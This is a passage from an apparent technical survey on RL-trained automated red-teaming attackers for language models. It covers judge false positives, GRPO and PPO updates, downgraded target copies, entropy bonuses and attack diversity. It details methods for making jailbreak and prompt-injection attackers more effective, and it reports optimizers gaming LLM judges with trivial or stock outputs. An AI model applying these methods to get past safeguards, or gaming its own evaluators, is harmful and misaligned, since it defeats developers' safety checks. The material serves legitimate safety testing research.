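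Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have led to the wrong classifier. The CREAK classifiers correctly labeled 78% of true and 75% of false test claims. The purpose-built ones recognized only 44% of false statements and 19% of the "neither" group, yet gave the more useful reward. Replacing the human labels with ChatGPT's also failed. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on about 54% of statements, and attackers trained with its labels again produced text with no apparent tendency to be false. The better reward required 40,000 human judgments, and even the two human readers agreed on only 60.5% of statements.

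### Why rare successes make false ones common

Consider an attacker that really succeeds in 0.5% of attempts and a judge that seems good. The judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. Out of 100,000 attacks:

- 500 really succeed, and the judge flags 450 of them.
- 99,500 fail, and the judge flags 1,990 of them.
- The judge therefore flags 2,440 attacks, of which 450, or about 18%, are real.

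The reported success rate is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and more than four-fifths of the reward goes to attacks that failed. This happens because real successes are rare. If the attacker succeeded 40% of the time, about 97% of the attacks flagged by the same judge would be real successes. False successes are therefore most harmful early in training against a strong target, when the attacker has few real successes to learn from.

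Training then increases the proportion of false successes. Suppose the attacker finds a type of harmless reply that the judge flags 60% of the time. An attacker that always elicits this reply gets an average reward of 0.6 per attempt, up from 0.024 at the start, and its reported success rate is 60% even though its real success rate is zero. The judge's 2% error rate applied to the attacker's original output and no longer holds once training has changed that output.

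### How often judges are wrong

Several recent papers compared their judges with human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a single judge on 270 replies, and *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defense for models that take audio input, checked one on 500. The false-positive column gives the share of harmless replies the judge flagged, and the false-negative column the share of harmful replies it missed. The last column applies both rates to an attacker with a true success rate of 0.5%.

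| Source | Agreement with humans | False positives | False negatives | Flagged successes that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 89.0% | 2.3% | 23.6% | 14% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 86.7% | about 13% | about 13% | 3% |
| *SARSteer* | 90.8% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3% |

The three agreement figures are similar, but the errors behind them are very different, so agreement alone is a poor guide to whether a judge is fit to train an attacker. Published error rates also need checking. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports 3.7% false positives and 9.6% false negatives, but these appear to be shares of all 270 replies. Its other figures imply that the judge flagged 10 of about 75 harmless replies, which gives the 13% in the table. The last column is probably too pessimistic for raw attack logs, where most failures are flat refusals that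 a judge can easily recognize.

Error rates vary by subject as well. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the evaluators missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, and their false positive rate was highest for chemical threats, at 7.6%. Measured success rates also depend on the judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that two newly released judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models.

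*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies to five kinds of attack, and four common safety judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of those replies. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the replies harmful, or about 22%. (The text gives the harmful share as 78%, but this conflicts with its counts and with its remark that labels became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale.) Another judge had already flagged all 6,642 replies, so the sample leaves out the easy refusals. The results therefore show how judges perform on replies that one judge has already flagged, rightly or wrongly, which is the kind of reply that training an attacker produces. They don't show that judges are useless on ordinary output.

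The same audit shows how errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed.

### How training finds the judge's errors

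An attacker can exploit a judge's error only if it writes an output that triggers the error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems instead of attacks, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some of the judges they used accepted empty answers, and one marked a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. They defined each trick's exposure as the rate at which the model wrote it before training multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it.

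For example, suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If it uses a trick in 2% of them and the judge accepts that trick 60% of the time, the model receives about three false rewards per step. If it uses another trick in 0.2% of its answers and the judge accepts that one 95% of the time, it receives about one false reward every two steps. The common trick should take over first, although the judge is more likely to accept the rare one when it appears.

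This prediction held in all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited its judge. The trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of them. But the team had taught the model the tricks beforehand because it almost never produced them naturally, and in runs without this preparation, the model did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the account of which error comes first than for how often exploitation happens in practice.

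Two of its other findings are relevant to red teaming. The model exploited its judges only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. An attacker facing a strong target is in a similar position for much of its training. The more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) was also easier to exploit. On hard problems, the model exploited it in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one.

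Optimizers also learn which wording a judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompts to raise its scores from a judge of written explanations. It learned to wrap every explanation in stock phrases full of terms the judge favored. The judge's agreement with people was 80% on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

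A stronger judge may help. In formal reasoning, where a capable judge can check the work, *RLSR* (2025) found that models in training quickly learned to fool small judges, but not GPT-4o, with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. It is often less clear whether a reply is harmful. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed as safe, and each caught only one.

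The kind of error a judge makes also matters, because a target in safety training benefits when the judge misses harmful replies, while an attacker benefits when it flags harmless ones. On one human-labeled test set, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 harmful replies and made no confident false alarms. This pattern is worrying if the judge is used to train targets, but much better if it is used to train attackers. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds when an attacker is optimized against Jev.

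### Checks and what they cost

A second judge, kept out of the reward, can score the same replies during training. If the success rate rises under the training judge but not under the second, the attacker is probably exploiting the training judge. This takes one more call per reply, or less if the developer scores only a sample. But different judges make some of the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 repeated 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, whereas independent errors would have produced about three. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Agreement between judges is therefore only weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is a useful warning. A different kind of judge, such as a program, is preferable where one exists.

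Human readers are the best check on flagged successes, and a modest sample is enough to reveal a serious problem. If people read 100 flagged attacks and confirm 18, the true share is probably between 12% and 27%. Multiplying the reported success rate by the confirmed share gives a corrected rate. In the example above, 2.44% × 18.4% is 0.45%, close to the true 0.5%. The remaining gap comes from successes the judge missed, which are hard to find because they make up only about one in 1,950 unflagged attacks in the example. Human readers also disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues' two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance, and no reply in the judge's confident blind spot was rated harmful by both.

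People should also read more than one flagged reply per goal. A single false positive is enough to mark a goal as reached, so more attempts make a false success more likely. If each flagged reply has an 18% chance of being a real success, ten of them have about an 86% chance of including at least one. This assumes that errors are independent, but errors on the same goal often have the same cause.

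Validity filters take less compute because simple programs can do most of the checking. Slingshot's gibberish check looks for repeated characters, little variety in word sequences, and text that compresses unusually well. Such filters sometimes reject a strange-looking attack that works, so a developer should keep the rejects and occasionally read them.

Test designers should also set the attacker's goal themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker that could choose both the term the target had to produce and the prompt around it. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, since language models tend to continue a repetition, and earned a high score that didn't measure the defense's strength. Fixing the term in advance prevents this.

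OpenAI's rule against attacks that already contain the forbidden content prevents a related false success, in which the target only repeats or polishes what it was given. A simple way to enforce the rule is to send the attack alone to the judge and give no reward if the judge finds the forbidden content in it. This adds a judge call for every attack and will reject some legitimate attacks that quote harmful text to provoke something worse. The check is especially important for methods like Atoxia, in which the attacker writes the opening of the harmful answer.

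Some checks should come before training. Following Lyu and colleagues, a developer can sample the untrained attacker, group the false positives by type and see which type would earn the most reward. Their sample of 4,000 answers was about 5% of the number in one training run. Blocking the worst type is worthwhile but doesn't end the problem. In each of four runs where the team blocked one trick by rule, the model exploited another. A developer also needs to repeat these tests whenever the judge changes. This can be very cheap. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents.

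## Updating the attacker when most attacks fail

After the judge scores a batch of attacks, the training algorithm uses the scores to update the attacker's weights. It subtracts the expected reward from each attack's reward to get that attack's advantage. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

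### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and video games. Applied to an attacker, one round runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes a batch of attacks, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. A value model, usually a network about as large as the attacker, estimates at each token what reward the finished attack will earn. The advantage A measures how much better or worse the result was.
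3. The algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to increase the average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ). Here ρ is a token's new probability divided by its recorded one, and clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common value for ε is 0.2.
4. The algorithm repeats step 3 several times on the same batch, and then the attacker writes a new one.

Suppose a token in an attack had a probability of 10%. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops improving once that probability rises to 12% if the attack succeeded, or falls to 8% if it failed. This limit is useful because the advantages describe attacks by the old version of the attacker and become unreliable as the attacker changes. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39,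 worse than random. Clipping only removes the incentive for a large change, though, and as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, it doesn't bound the ratio or the KL divergence.

The value model is the main drawback. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that this model takes a lot of memory and computation and is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward, as is usual for attacks.

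### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* therefore introduced GRPO, which has no value model. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of attacks, and the group's average reward r̄ serves as the expectation. The advantage of attack i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the attack gets the same advantage. The rest of the update resembles PPO's, except that GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this leaves two models in memory, the attacker and the reference, instead of three.

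If 2 attacks succeed in a group of 16 on one goal, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125 and the population standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33 = −0.38. The positive and negative advantages cancel, since 2 × 2.65 and 14 × 0.38 are both about 5.3. With only one success in the group, the advantages would be +3.87 and −0.26, so each success is reinforced more strongly when successes are rarer.

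*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and made a single update per batch. With a single update, the ratio ρ is exactly 1 when the algorithm computes it, so clipping has no effect. Only the learning rate (the size of each step) and the KL penalty then keep the attacker from changing too fast.

### How a robust target stalls training

If all 16 attacks fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group's 16 queries to the target do not improve the attacker. The table shows how quickly this becomes normal, assuming that every attack has the same chance of success. The last column gives the number of attacks needed to collect 32 groups of 16 that contain both a success and a failure.

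| Success chance per attack | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success | Attacks for 32 useful groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | about 630 |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | about 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | about 32,000 |

Real goals vary in difficulty, which makes this worse. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, the average success rate is still 1%, but only 8% of groups of 16 attacks contain a success.

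Training may also make the attacker worse. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trains models to write mathematical proofs, notes that the KL term still produces an update when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. For an attacker, this update pulls the model back toward the reference model, which is bad at attacking. PPO doesn't depend on groups, because it can credit a lone success against the value model's estimate, but it can't learn from successes that never occur either.

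### Graded rewards

The easiest remedy is a reward that distinguishes better failed attacks from worse ones. The previous section described two pieces of evidence that this helps, Lee and colleagues' comparison of rounded and unrounded verdicts and Slingshot's coherence score. However, *Align to Misalign* (2026) notes that hand-written scoring templates bring in their designers' biases.

GRPO can also amplify noise in the judge's scores, because dividing by σ removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose 15 failed attacks score 0.01 and a sixteenth scores 0.03. The sixteenth gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single real success scoring 1 among 15 zeros. If the 0.02 difference is noise, it affects the attacker's update as much as a real success would. Without the division, the advantage would be about 0.02, compared with 0.94 for a real success. Developers who use graded scores should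 therefore consider omitting the division or ignoring groups whose scores are nearly equal.

A similar problem arises when a reward has several parts, because the part that varies most within the group dominates the advantage. AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker and target together, normalizes each part separately.

### Larger groups, filtering and reuse

A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but each attack's chance of success stays the same. With 1,600 attacks at a 1% success chance, groups of 16 cover 100 goals, and about 15 groups contain a success. Groups of 64 cover 25 goals, and about 12 contain one. Larger groups are therefore useful mainly when the developer can run more queries or cares about a few hard goals.

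*DAPO* (2025) instead uses "dynamic sampling", which discards every group with uniform results and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. It reached the same performance faster on reasoning problems, though *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the extra computation did not guarantee better results. Progress reports can hide this extra computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) observes that they usually count learning steps, each of which may take several rounds of sampling.

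Filtering takes more compute when more groups are uniform. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, only 15.75% of groups were uniform, but filtering still required 1.87 times as many outputs and 39.5% more training time. The team went back to GRPO despite slightly worse results. For an attacker with a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups are uniform. *PISmith* points out that filtering would discard almost the whole batch against a strong defense.

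Filtering also changes what the attacker learns. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering with a fixed group size removes the hardest goals most often, so training concentrates on goals of medium difficulty. This would be a serious loss for a red team, because the target resists the hardest goals best. The paper's remedy is to sample more outputs for those goals. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that filtering strengthens the average push away from a failed output much more than the push toward a successful one. This is because most failures are in uniform groups, which had no effect before filtering, while a rare success is nearly always in a mixed group already. But the attacker learns little from a failed phrasing about which phrasing would work.

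When all new attacks fail, the attacker can also learn from an old success. The method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once an output succeeds. If all outputs fail, it replaces one of them with a past success on the same prompt, when it has one. This saves queries, and the same method could train an attacker. However, it can't help with a goal that no attack has ever reached, and repeatedly rewarding the same old attack encourages the attacker to repeat it.

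### Easier targets first

When the attacker almost never succeeds, changing the target helps more than changing how training uses the failed attacks. Yin and colleagues, for example, trained against progressively harder targets and succeeded where direct training had failed. RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker, trains on an undefended and a defended target at the same time. In *PISmith*'s tests against the defended model Meta-SecAlign-8B, RL-Hammer succeeded in 48% of single attempts, compared with 5% for plain GRPO with the same starting model and data.

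A developer can also make the attacker's task easier without changing the target. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani et al. (2026) gave models part of the solution to a math problem and adjusted how much was revealed. The models learned to solve problems that they could not learn to solve through reinforcement learning alone. A developer could similarly give an attacker the opening of a working attack and gradually shorten it, although math results are only indirect evidence that this would work.

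An easier target may have different weaknesses from the intended one, so an attacker can become very good at tricks that fail against the intended target. Training against a weakened copy of the intended target reduces this mismatch.

### Auto-RT

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds its attacker around such a copy. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports the experiments in detail. The attacker writes a strategy, which is a general instruction for rephrasing requests. Another model applies the strategy to a harmful request, the rephrased request goes to the target, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 judges the reply. A strategy can therefore work for many requests, but its success also depends on how well the rephrasing model, which the team did not train, carries it out.

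Auto-RT adds two techniques to ordinary PPO training. Strategy pruning (called early-terminated exploration in the earlier version) abandons highly redundant strategies early, so that more attempts go to promising ones. Progressive reward tracking uses a copy of the target that has been downgraded by fine-tuning on harmful examples. An attack earns 0 if it fails on both models, 1 if it works only on the downgraded copy and 2 if it works on the target. The attacker can therefore start learning before its first success on the target.

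The copy must be weak enough to fail sometimes but still resemble the target. If it complied with everything, every attack would earn at least 1 and the copy would provide no information. Liu and colleagues made six copies of each of six targets by fine-tuning on increasing amounts of harmful data. They measured each copy's First Inverse Rate (FIR), which tracks how inconsistent its safety behavior has become. A sudden jump in FIR indicates that the fine-tuning, which until then mostly lowered the model's resistance, has started to damage its general behavior. The best attackers came from the last copy before the jump.

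The table averages results over all 16 open-weight targets in the full experiment, which date from 2023 and 2024. Similarity measures how alike the strategies are in meaning, so a lower score means more varied strategies. The last column gives the success rate of a second attack, after the team had defended the target against the strategies from the first.

| Attacker | Success rate | Similarity | Success after defense |
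|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 21.8% | 0.57 | 16.0% |
| With strategy pruning | 24.7% | 0.52 | 38.3% |
| With progressive reward tracking | 29.2% | 0.61 | 38.3% |
| With both (Auto-RT) | 38.4% | 0.52 | 38.2% |

The downgraded copy raised the success rate more than pruning did, and using both raised it by more than the sum of their separate gains. The copy helped most where PPO had almost nothing to learn from. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 0.5% with PPO alone, 0.6% with pruning, 8.2% with the copy and 13.5% with both. But the copy alone made the strategies more alike, so pruning was needed to restore variety. *Auto-RT* describes both components as improving variety, which the averages don't support.

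Auto-RT's success rate was on average 16.63 percentage points higher than PPO's, though the published abstract gives this figure as a maximum ("by up to 16.63%"). The largest gain was 42 points, on Gemma 2 2B, where the rate rose from 6.2% to 48.2%. The rate barely changed on Llama 3 8B, from 14.6% to 15.0%, and stayed at about 44.8% on Gemma 2 9B. On R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks, Auto-RT reached 12.5%, compared with 27.2% for prompting a model with examples of earlier strategies. AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks, had a higher average success rate than Auto-RT, at 55.2%, but this fell to 17.9% after the defense.

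The after-defense figures are weak evidence that Auto-RT keeps finding new weaknesses in a repaired model. Auto-RT's success rate on R2D2 rose from 12.5% to 41.8% after the team had defended the model, and the rate for pruning alone rose from 0.6% to 14.4% on Llama 2 7B. A working defense shouldn't make a target so much easier to attack. The defensive training may have damaged the targets, or the second search may have gone better.

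Fine-tuning a copy requires the target's weights. For black-box targets, the team instead made a downgraded version by putting harmful examples in the target's prompt. With this version, success rose from 5.0% to 14.9% on Llama 3 70B and from 4.5% to 14.5% on Qwen 2.5 72B. Both are open-weight models that the team treated as closed, and an outsider could do the same only with a service that accepts such a prompt. A developer testing its own model doesn't face this limit. A downgraded copy is a sensible choice when attacks almost never succeed even on the easiest goals.

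### Supervised warm starts

A warm start raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, and *Auto-RT*'s comparisons suggest that it can sometimes beat PPO by itself. One comparison fine-tuned the attacker on successful strategies collected by few-shot sampling, then sampled from the fine-tuned model. This beat PPO on at least seven of the 16 targets. On Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, it reached 38.3%, against 20.4% for PPO.

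However, the imitated attacks were brittle. After the team defended Qwen 2.5 3B against them, a second attack succeeded only 3.8% of the time, compared with 17.3% for PPO. Imitation also needs varied successful attacks to copy, so it suits a target on which attacks already succeed occasionally.

### Keeping the attacker exploring

When successes are rare, the attacker may settle on the few attacks that happened to work before it finds a generally effective approach. An entropy bonus rewards it for varied output. In *PISmith*'s experiments against Meta-SecAlign-8B, plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of single attempts and the full method in 87%. The full method's rate fell to 9% without the entropy bonus, and to 57% without the extra weight that *PISmith* gives to rare successes. Exploration therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but the attacker also had to learn more from each success.

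The entropy bonus needs a limit because, when almost every attack fails, it can be the strongest term in the objective, and the attacker can earn it by writing random tokens. *PISmith* turns the bonus off once entropy is above a set level.

*DAPO* promotes exploration by raising only the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability in one round stops at 60% for a token that started at 50%, but at 1.2% for one that started at 1%. A higher limit lets unusual wording that worked become common sooner. Other methods change the objective so that the attacker writes each attack with probability proportional to its reward.

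### Signs of a failing run

A low success rate early in training could mean that the run is slow or that it has stalled. The developer can get a baseline by testing the frozen attacker. If 300 trial attacks produce no success, the true rate is probably below 1%, and the developer should expect at least 85% of groups of 16 to be uniform. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats the share of uniform groups as a warning sign.

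Developers training an attacker should count groups with a real success separately from groups with any difference in reward. Suppose all 16 attacks in a group fail and one is also invalid, so its reward is −0.2 instead of 0. The invalid attack gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each. This group counts as having signal because its rewards differ, but the attacker learns only to format its output correctly, and the update makes the 15 other failed attacks slightly more probable. Side conditions such as novelty can have a similar effect. *Auto-RT* describes attackers drifting toward satisfying these conditions when their attacks keep failing.

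Attacks can grow longer for a reason unrelated to skill. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each attack before averaging over the group, so a failure with an advantage of −0.38 carries a penalty of 0.0076 per token at 50 tokens but only 0.00076 at 500. The attacker may therefore drift toward long failures. *DAPO* instead averages over all tokens in the batch. An attack that reaches the length limit may also end before the marker that the program needs to extract it. *What Broke & Why* advises against giving such an output the full penalty, because it may have been a good answer that was cut short.

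These measurements are most informative in combination:

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no groups with a success, KL near zero | The attacker has barely changed | An easier target, a downgraded copy or a warm start |
| Reward near zero, entropy falling | The attacker is narrowing onto a few lucky attacks | An earlier checkpoint with an entropy bonus |
| Many groups with differences in reward, few with a success | Formatting, side conditions or judge noise are driving the updates | Removing those terms briefly, or dropping groups with nearly equal scores |
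| KL and invalid outputs rising, reward flat | The text is degenerating | A lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty or a smaller entropy bonus |
| Length rising toward the limit, success flat | Long failures carry too little penalty, or the limit is cutting attacks off | Averaging over all tokens, and counting cut-off attacks separately |

In *PISmith*'s stalled run with standard GRPO, the average reward stayed near zero while entropy collapsed. A developer who watches only the reward might wait for the attacker to improve, although it has already stopped trying different attacks.

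## Why attackers settle on a few attacks

An attacker that finds one reliable attack tends to keep repeating it, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did with its questions about being invisible. Researchers call this mode collapse. It happens because the training objective favors an attacker that uses few attacks, and training on small samples can reduce the variety further.

### What the objective favors

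Take a single instruction, and let R(x) be the average reward of attack x over the answers the target might give. The objective with the KL penalty is then to maximize

Σ π(x) R(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where the sums run over all possible attacks and the probabilities π(x) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for such constraints:

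1. Add λ( Σ π(x) − 1 ) to the objective and set the derivative for each π(x) to zero. This gives R(x) − β( log( π(x)/π₀(x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.
2. Rearrange to get log π(x) = log π₀(x) + R(x)/β + c, where c is the same for every attack.
3. Take the exponential of both sides and choose c so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The result is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( R(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp( R(x)/β ) over all attacks. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that no other solution is as good. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is constant, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

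*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp( R(x)/β ) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best attacker puts all its probability on the attacks with the highest reward, even if it explored thoroughly during training.

Dividing the formula for attack a by the formula for attack b removes Z and gives their odds:

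π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π₀(a) / π₀(b) ) · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

Suppose the untrained attacker writes fictional scenarios nine times as often as requests to reformat a text. Every fictional scenario gets a reward of 1.0 and every reformatting request gets 0.8, so both kinds of attack work well. The table shows what the best attacker does at different penalties.

| β | Reference odds multiplied by | Odds after training | Share of reformatting requests |
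|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 11 to 1 | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 24 to 1 | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 490 to 1 | 0.2% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that collapse is often the correct solution to the objective. The odds of one attack over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. When the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward attack by about 22,000. An entropy bonus has the same problem, though it doesn't favor the attacks that the reference model already preferred.

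If both families earn the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every value of β, so weakening the penalty can't help the rare family catch up. To become equally probable at β = 0.2, the rare family would have to earn 0.2 × ln 9, or 0.44, more than the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues correct for this by using the relation to raise the reward of rare successes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, holding that the penalty prevents mode collapse because π* gives some probability to everything the reference model might write. But that probability can be too small to produce variety in practice. At odds of 490 to 1, a batch of 100 attacks has an 82% chance of containing no reformatting request. Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the original model's variety, which is reasonable for a large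 β but not for the small values that many attackers use.

### What sampling adds

The formula describes the attacker that perfect training would eventually produce. In practice, the attacker learns only from the attacks it samples, so training doesn't reinforce a family of attacks that is missing from the sample.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyzed this for GRPO on reasoning tasks, without a KL penalty. Every success in a group gets the same advantage A⁺, so a family that appears three times gets three times the reinforcement of one that appears once. Take two families that always succeed and that the model writes with probabilities p₁ and p₂. In a group of K outputs, the expected change in their log odds is

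η · A⁺ · K · (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the learning rate. The more common family gains, which makes its next gain larger. A family with a probability far below 1/K rarely appears in a group, and it loses probability when the others gain because the total must stay at 1. In a small simulation with three correct answers that started out equally probable, GRPO still collapsed onto whichever one it happened to sample more often.

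*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that a common outcome gains more probability than an equally rewarded rare one, even when exact averages replace samples. This happens because an outcome's update is proportional to its probability times its advantage. In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a policy trained with GRPO ended up mostly in one of them, despite an entropy bonus. The effect weakens as failures disappear, because successes then have almost no advantage over the average.

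A KL penalty counteracts this drift by moving the odds between equally rewarded attack families back toward those of the reference model. If the penalty is weak and the run is short, the attacker may end up with an even narrower range of attacks than the formula predicts.

Group size matters as well. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N outputs produces an update but contains no success from a given rare family:

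(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Here μ is the chance that an output succeeds, and τ is the chance that it both succeeds and belongs to the rare family. The table applies this to an attacker with μ = 10% and τ = 1%.

| Group size | Groups that produce an update | Groups that update without the rare family |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 16% |
| 16 | 81% | 67% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 8% |

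A typical group size of 16 is therefore among the worst for rare families in this example. Very small groups seldom harm rare families, but only because such groups seldom teach the attacker anything. Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, where medium-sized groups lost the most variety. The pattern also appeared in a language model trained on math, where groups of 8 gave a higher success rate than groups of 2 with one attempt per problem, but a lower one with 256 attempts.

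None of these three papers studied attackers, and their simulations treat each output as separate, whereas in a language model, reinforcing one attack can also make related attacks more likely. The narrowing can be mild in red teaming too. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from the untrained Qwen3-8B were only slightly more varied than those from their best trained attackers. The attackers' detailed instructions probably force some variety.

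### Measuring variety

Self-BLEU scores an attack by how many of its short word sequences also occur in the other attacks, so it misses a trick that the attacker repeats in new words. The score also depends on the comparison set. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares each new attack with a pool of earlier successes, and a larger pool will contain more overlaps by chance.

Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. An encoder turns each attack x into a vector φ(x), and the distance between two attacks is

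1 − φ(x)·φ(x′) / ( ‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖ )

which is one minus their cosine similarity. The average over all pairs measures the variety of the set. This can detect a paraphrase that Self-BLEU misses, but it combines topic, length, style and strategy in one number. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that variety in embeddings need not mean variety in attack style or in the type of harm. The same trick applied to two different goals can produce distant vectors, so it is better to compare attacks on the same goal.

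Strategy labels measure variety in technique. After a person or program labels each successful attack, developers can summarize the labels in several ways. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of successes in category k. This is the chance that two randomly drawn successes have different labels. *AutoPI* (2026) measures coverage, the share of known techniques with at least one success. The two can rank attackers in opposite order, as in this example with ten techniques:

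| Attacker's successes | Coverage | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|
| 91% from one technique, 1% from each of the other nine | 100% | 0.17 |
| Half from one technique, half from another | 20% | 0.50 |

Coverage counts a technique in full after a single lucky success, while rare techniques barely change the Gini–Simpson index, so it makes sense to report both. Coverage also rises with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal sample sizes. The paper labels each attack from its text alone, so an attacker gets no credit for a technique it only intended to use. Labels of any kind miss differences within a category and strategies that have no label.

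A developer can also keep a collection of known attacks out of training and measure how much of it the attacker covers. *PIPETTE* did this with ChatInject, a set of prompt injections. The attackers it studied satisfied their diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of the unseen attacks stopped improving during training. This measure counts only attacks that others have already found, so it misses any that are new.

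### Three runs that narrowed

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) tried to reproduce the loss of attack variety that AdvGRPO had first reported, and tracked it through training. The study used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker, the smaller Phi-4-mini as the target and the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 AdvBench requests and was rewarded only for success. After every two attacker updates, the target was trained to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava ran this three times with different random seeds. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

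To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. If d_b is the average embedding distance between the attacks on request b, then

retained diversity = Σ d_b(trained attacker) / Σ d_b(untrained attacker)

A value of 1 means no change, and Tava treated a value below 0.75 as a clear loss. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of requests on which the first attack beat the original target rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. With eight attempts per request, the attacker reached 100% in every run, so a developer looking only at success rates would have seen no sign of a problem.

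An early check of variety would also have been misleading. Retained diversity initially rose in two of the three runs, to 1.41 and 1.66, and in all three it first fell below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12.

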